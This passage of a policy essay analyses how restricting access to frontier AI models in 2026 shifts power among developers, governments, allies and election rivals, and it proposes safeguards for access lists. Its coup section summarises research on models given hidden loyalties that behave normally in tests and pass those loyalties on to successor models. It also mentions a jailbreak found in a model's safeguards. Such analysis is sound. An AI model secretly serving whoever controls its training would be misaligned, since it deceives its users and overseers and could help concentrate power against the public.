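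The narrower ban would reverse the arrangement developers have now. A bank could use a frontier model to rewrite its payment software, but the model's owner could not use it to improve the next model. This would restrict the process most likely to drive a takeoff, and it would affect ordinary customers little at first. It would also stop some useful work. OpenAI argues that an automated researcher could study how to make AI safe, and safety research often uses the same experiments and code as other AI research.

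Congress would first have to decide which research the ban covers, a question Lorica also raises. Under the broad definition in Kavukcuoglu's interview, the ban would cover everyday work at every large AI company, such as asking a model to find a bug in training software. If the law banned only research with no human involvement, a company could comply by having an employee approve each step without reading it. Most of Google DeepMind's code changes would already be legal, since a person contributes to 88% of them.

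A request to speed up a data-processing program looks the same whether the program serves a bank or a training run, so filters on the model would help little. Inspectors could instead check developers' records of which accounts start training runs, how much computing power each experiment uses, and how much their agents cost. If a rule barred agents from starting or altering a large training run without a named person's approval, those records would contain evidence of whether developers had followed it. Large training runs also need thousands of chips in one place, which are harder to hide than software. Smaller experiments would be much easier to disguise, and many improvements in methods begin with them.

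An inspector could also watch the results and treat unexplained acceleration as a warning, but METR's study suggests that measuring it would be uncertain. After eleven weeks inside one cooperative company, METR's estimates still ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, and it could only guess how much of the speedup was due to AI. That may be enough to justify a closer look, but a court would want more evidence before fining anyone. Congress could get more by demanding the unredacted evidence, and Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal to subpoena Anthropic for it.

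A ban in the United States would not bind Moonshot or Z.ai, whose open-weight models are only months behind. American developers would have good reason to resist a ban unless the same limits applied in China, and each side would want to see the other's research records. Even American companies would want to see each other's records under Pachocki's proposal for agreed limits. Those records contain the information Anthropic redacted to keep it from competitors, so the inspectors would have to be people every company trusted not to pass it on.

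## Who gains power when access is restricted

A developer that keeps a model to itself gains mainly in AI research. If it shares the model with a list of approved organisations, those organisations gain too, and so does any government that can decide who joins the list. A company on the list may lose most of its advantage on the day the public gets the model, but officials can use their power to decide who gets access again with later models.

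### What an early user can keep

Suppose two security companies compete to protect a hospital in Lyon. One gets a restricted model in April and uses it to find serious flaws in the kind of software hospitals run. In May the hospital signs a three-year contract with that company. By the end of August the other company can download a model with similar hacking ability, but the contract still has more than two and a half years to run.

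Faster programming gives a company little advantage once everyone has it, but the contracts, customer data and reputation it gains while access is restricted can outlast the restriction. Brokat, the German company that sold strong encryption to banks in the 1990s, used its head start to build advantages of this kind.

Axios wrote in June that cybersecurity companies, which had long competed mainly on talent, data and infrastructure, were now also competing on access to models. It left open whether companies with access would build products that others could not match, and there is still little public evidence that they have. Anthropic's terms make such products harder to build. Glasswing partners worked on their own code and open-source code, and a security firm now needs separate approval before using the model for clients. The nine weeks between Mythos Preview and Fable also left little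 time to win large customers.

### The developers as kingmakers

Anthropic and OpenAI benefit no matter which security company wins the hospital's contract, which is why Axios called them cybersecurity's "kingmakers". Selective access let them hold back dangerous abilities and still earn money from their strongest models while they considered going public. A place on a model's access list loses value once the model is released publicly, but a developer that stays at the frontier can draw up another list for its next model, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Cyber in November.

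Anthropic's choice of partners also affected who learned of dangers to their own systems. The Next Web reported that euro-area finance ministers and the European Central Bank demanded access after learning that Mythos had found flaws in systems European banks relied on. No European institution could see the findings. According to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, Anthropic also turned down a meeting with members of the European Parliament and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice.

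Somebody had to choose the first users, and Anthropic's choices were defensible. It looked for organisations whose software many others depend on, and its launch partners included its competitors Google and Microsoft. The stronger complaint is that a private company made such important decisions without having to explain them to anyone it left out.

### Power that outlasts each model

The government's power comes from law and from developers' fear of how officials might use it. The Commerce Department lifted its controls on Anthropic's models but could still cut off access again, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). In July a source told CNBC that the Gold Eagle programme would put the White House in charge of approving which companies could use new models, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*. The White House says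 companies decide for themselves.

According to RUSI, developers find such pressure hard to resist because they have no shared standard for access, so each negotiates alone. A developer that the government has just labelled a supply chain risk would find it hard to refuse a voluntary request. A common standard would make it easier for developers to resist together.

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress describes two hypothetical abuses. Before an election, the administration could secretly approve the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner and leave out the Democratic National Committee. A president could also hold back one company's model while letting through a competitor's, perhaps a company in which the president's family has invested.

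Even a short lead in access to a model could have a large effect just before an election. A party that got a better model 13 days early, as GPT-5.6's first users did, would gain little in June. In late October, it could use those days to test messages, write advertisements and analyse voter data, while the other party would not get the model until after the votes had been counted.

### Secret rules and large companies

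In September, a 28-member coalition, from Public Citizen on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right, asked President Trump to publish the review framework. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), the coalition accepted that officials might need to withhold parts of the framework, but warned that sharing it only with the largest AI companies could entrench those companies' models and "enable regulatory capture", in which an industry comes to control the officials who oversee it.

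*The White House gave Big Tech an AI cheat sheet*, an opinion article in the conservative Washington Examiner, made much the same argument. In June, before the framework existed, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) complained that nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to win approval.

Uncertainty about reviews hurts small developers more than large ones. Suppose a start-up spends $20 million a month, has $120 million in the bank and earns nothing until its first model goes on sale. An unexpected two-month review uses up a third of its money. A large developer facing the same delay keeps selling its previous model, and if it has read the framework, it can plan the launch around the review.

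But few small companies can afford to train a frontier model, so the cost of computing power probably protects the incumbents more than the secrecy does. The incumbents also suffered in June, when Anthropic lost its best products for weeks and OpenAI had to delay a planned launch. While officials were still considering what became the June order, Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, wrote that the administration was "not in the business of picking winners and losers", according to Axios. Her statement was therefore one of intent rather than a defence of what followed.

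Some of the president's allies also objected. According to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026), David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warned that restricting the best American models would undercut the strategy of winning the AI race through innovation.

### What allied governments did

The order of 12 June cut off allies along with everyone else. In South Korea it affected Samsung Electronics, SK hynix and SK Telecom, all members of Project Glasswing, and disrupted the work of a government internet security agency, according to Asia Business Daily's *Korea Scrambles Over 'Mythos' Export Controls... Sovereign AI Gains Momentum*. Kim (2026) reports in *Mythos Export Controls?* that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said the order showed how vulnerable a country becomes when it depends too heavily on particular models.

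| Government | What it did or asked for |
|---|---|
| France | Adopted a model based on technology from Mistral, a French developer; its domestic intelligence agency dropped the American data company Palantir for a French one |
| Germany | Its domestic intelligence agency also replaced Palantir with a European supplier |
| European Union | Sought guaranteed access to American chips and models; published a plan in July for testing advanced models and getting secure access to them |
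| South Korea | Faced growing calls to develop its own security capabilities |
| United Arab Emirates | Asked for trusted partners to help set the rules |

The details on Germany and the July plan come from the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*. TechRepublic's *India's Sovereign AI Push Runs Into US Model Access Limits* (2026) described a similar debate in India about banks, telecoms companies and public agencies that had built important work on American models.

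The order probably gave a much better argument to officials who already wanted European suppliers, but it did not cause all of this. France's prime minister announced the Mistral and Palantir decisions on 16 June, four days after Lutnick's letter, and governments rarely choose an intelligence supplier that quickly.

Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears*, thinks Europeans overreacted. In his view, the order was a hasty response to a reported jailbreak, using the only tool officials had. A government that wanted to coerce its allies could do it without ordering its most profitable companies to stop serving customers. Reiners is probably right about the motive, but the hospital in Lyon would still have lost Fable for 18 days.

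In late June the European Union joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on AI supply chains, after receiving informal assurances that it would not have to copy American chip export controls. Its senior digital official, Roberto Viola, also asked for guaranteed access to American chips and models. Reiners writes that this was Viola's most important request and that he did not get the guarantee.

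An ally can fall months behind even when a developer is willing to help, as happened to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Anthropic agreed in principle in June to give ENISA access to Mythos, but the agency was not testing Mythos 5 until September, five months after Anthropic announced the first Mythos model. OpenAI gave it GPT-6 Astra within about a week of release, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. By then Anthropic had a newer version, Mythos 5.1, but Techzine reported that ENISA did not have it.

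The European Commission said in the spring that it could use its enforcement powers under the AI Act to get access to Mythos if necessary. Those powers began in August, and the Commission got access the following month. A Commission spokesperson credited constructive collaboration, though the legal power may have made Anthropic more willing to collaborate.

Some Europeans want to bargain for access. Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea supply equipment or components that American AI companies need, and Europe could offer sites and electricity for data centres. Caffarra (2026) objects in *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding* that giving American companies permits, cheap energy and tax breaks in return for access would leave Europe more dependent on them.

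Other governments can use models that nobody can switch off. RUSI notes that Singapore's national AI programme builds on Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The American government gained leverage over its allies in June but also gave them a reason to reduce that leverage, much as its limits on satellite images had encouraged foreign governments to buy their own satellites.

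### How a small group could seize power

Losing access for 18 days is a mild harm compared with a coup. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, Forethought, 2025) argues that advanced AI could let a handful of people, or even one person, take over an established democracy.

Their argument begins with the people whom anyone seizing power needs today. Soldiers have to follow illegal orders, officials have to carry them out and technicians have to keep the systems running. Any of them can refuse or warn others. If each of n people independently has a probability p of doing so, the chance that everyone goes along is

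(1 − p)^n

If a conspiracy needs 100 people and each independently has a 5% chance of refusing, the chance that everyone complies is about 0.6%. If it needs only five, the chance is about 77%. Real conspirators choose their helpers carefully and people influence one another, so these figures don't measure the actual risk, but they illustrate how much easier it is to get everyone to comply when fewer people are needed.

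Exclusive access is one of several ways AI could concentrate power. A few people at the top of an AI company or a government might control systems far better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion, hacking and weapons design, and they could use those systems to gain power over their rivals.

Whoever controls a model's training might also give it a hidden loyalty, so that it secretly serves them while behaving normally in tests. Other organisations would then buy and use the model. If AI systems do much of the research on their successors, the model could also pass this loyalty on to later ones.

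The last danger is that military and government leaders could replace people with AI systems that obey them personally. A head of state could openly order systems that follow the leader's instructions, and there would be fewer soldiers and officials left to refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar treat these dangers as separate, so a coup would not need all of them, though they can reinforce one another.

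Only exclusive access depends directly on confinement. An access list that leaves out a president's opponents, the courts and the press would widen the gap between those who have the model and those who don't. If the public has the same model as officials, a newspaper can use it to investigate them and a legislature can use it to check their plans. Wide access would not fully close the gap, because developers would still have unreleased models and far more computing power than their customers.

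A developer could put a hidden loyalty into a model with a billion users as easily as into one with 200, and would reach more institutions with the larger one. But confinement would make the loyalty harder to find, since fewer outsiders would test the model. Anthropic's launch of Fable involved concealment much milder than a hidden loyalty. When a request looked like distillation, the company's filters switched it to a weaker model without telling the user, although they did tell users about other switches. Researchers objected, and Anthropic apologised and made the switch visible on 11 June, according to the Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026).

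A government could replace its staff with a model that anyone can buy, and cheap, widely available AI might even make this happen sooner. The important question here is whose orders the systems follow. LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* proposes that legislators approve the most important government AI systems, roughly as the US Senate confirms senior officials. Legislators could ask how a system would behave in legal and moral grey areas, which are hard to settle in a statute.

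### The security case for few holders

People who favour restriction can reply that wide access gives power to criminals and hostile states as well as to newspapers. Leicht's *Locked Down* describes security hawks who see powerful AI on everyone's computer as a threat to the state's monopoly on violence. This argument is also democratic, because voters choose a government partly to protect them, and a government that can no longer stop attacks on hospitals or power grids is less able to do what they chose it for.

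There is evidence that frontier AI can help attackers. Britain's AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview completed expert-level hacking tasks more than 70% of the time, according to CEPS's *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026). RUSI cites Anthropic's account of a Chinese state-sponsored group that used a commercially available model in late 2025 to automate most of an operation against about 30 targets. An attacker with one working exploit can use it on every organisation that has not yet installed the patch.

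Restriction also makes supervision more practical. Inspectors can visit a few developers, examine their security and demand their logs, but they cannot do this for everyone who has downloaded a model. METR needed eleven weeks to study AI research at a single company. If 50 companies had equally strong models, inspectors would need either many more people or much shorter visits. A government could also more easily hold three companies responsible for an accident than trace an altered copy of a model to an unknown user.

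A developer that sells hosted access to a model can have a billion customers and still be the only organisation that holds the weights, so selling a model to everyone doesn't give everyone control of it. On this view, the public can have most of the benefits while a few well-supervised companies keep the weights, which are the dangerous part.

A major attack might concentrate power too. If misuse of AI caused a blackout or an epidemic, voters might support emergency powers much broader than an access list. A restriction that prevented such an attack could therefore protect civil liberties better than open access would.

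Much of this is persuasive, but it depends on somebody supervising the few holders, and because the American reviews were secret, outsiders couldn't judge how well officials supervised them. A small number of holders is also easier to capture. A president who wanted to misuse frontier AI would only have to pressure three or four chief executives, and Lutnick's letter took effect in about 90 minutes.

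The Stimson Center adds that restriction can take money and attention away from defence. While officials were limiting access to Mythos, the administration proposed cutting $700 million from the budget of CISA, the agency that helps protect American computer networks. The Stimson Center concedes that a temporary limit may have been right for Mythos because it was the first model of its kind.

The security argument best supports a short restriction on abilities such as building exploits, because defenders can reduce the danger by fixing vulnerabilities before others catch up. It gives little reason to keep a model's ordinary programming and research skills from most businesses, and Anthropic avoids doing so through its split between Fable and Mythos.

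### Safeguards for an access list

The simplest safeguard is to publish the criteria for access, as Anthropic and OpenAI now partly do for their security programmes. Applicants can read what kinds of work qualify and what evidence to send. If the government also published its definition of a trusted partner, Conner's hypothetical about the two party committees would be harder to carry out, because officials would have to explain why similar organisations got different answers.

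A published rule helps a refused applicant only if someone else can check how officials or companies applied it. Anthropic lets people reapply after seven days, but Anthropic also makes the second decision. A proper appeal would require written reasons and a reviewer with no stake in the first decision. The government gave companies left out of the GPT-5.6 preview no comparable process.

Time limits worked well for satellites, but the June 2026 order doesn't limit how long a model may stay with trusted partners alone. The three years allowed for satellites would be far too long for AI, since an open-weight model took less than five months to approach Mythos Preview's skill at building exploits. A limit of 60 or 90 days, with published reasons for any extension, would fit that pace better. Near an election, even 60 days could be too long for political organisations.

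Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that AI developers share their strongest systems with several institutions that can check one another. While access is limited to an approved list, this could mean that congressional auditors and the courts get any model that executive agencies use, and that no party organisation gets a model before its opponents do. Nothing made public in 2026 appears to guarantee either condition.

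Giving commercial rivals access has worked better. Amazon, which develops its own models, found the jailbreak in Fable's safeguards. Rivals have the skill to find faults and a reason to report them. They also have a reason to exaggerate, so independent testers should confirm their findings.

When the Commerce Department restricted access in June, several proposals existed for sharing control with allies, but no arrangement was in place. More than 100 American and allied security experts signed an open letter asking the department to lift the restrictions. The following month, delegates from national AI safety institutes met in Seoul and asked to be informed earlier of any similar action (Yoo, 2026, *US Mythos restrictions unsettle AI safety institutes, South Korean official says*). Advance notice would be a modest concession, and it would have given the Korean companies in Glasswing time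 to finish urgent repairs.

The German Marshall Fund article proposes a transatlantic working group to settle disputes over export controls on AI. At a G7 summit in June, the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI called for an American-led coalition with binding rules, including on access. In July, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an American-led standards body similar to FINRA, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. A Lawfare discussion raised the problem that allies may not accept an American body funded by the industry as an international authority. Under any of these plans, allies would need a vote or at least a right to object, because taking part in discussions would not have kept Fable running on 12 June.

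Microsoft has offered European customers another protection by promising to go to court if a government ever orders it to suspend its services in Europe. The promise is of some use when officials issue a formal order, but a restriction lasting two or three weeks will usually end before a court can decide whether it was legal. Legion LegalTech's lawsuit over Fable, for example, ended without a ruling because the government withdrew its controls first.

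Informal requests are harder still to challenge. OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6, so a customer who wanted to sue would have had no order to challenge in court. It is also unclear who besides the developers would have the right to sue, a question raised by Dean Ball, whom thezvi quotes. Congress could make review possible by requiring officials to put every request to limit a model in writing, give reasons, and notify the organisations affected.

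Courts have been more useful for getting information. Protect Democracy, an American legal group, sued federal agencies over the unpublished framework (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). By 15 September the government had handed over 132 pages. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that the pages revealed the framework only "very partly".
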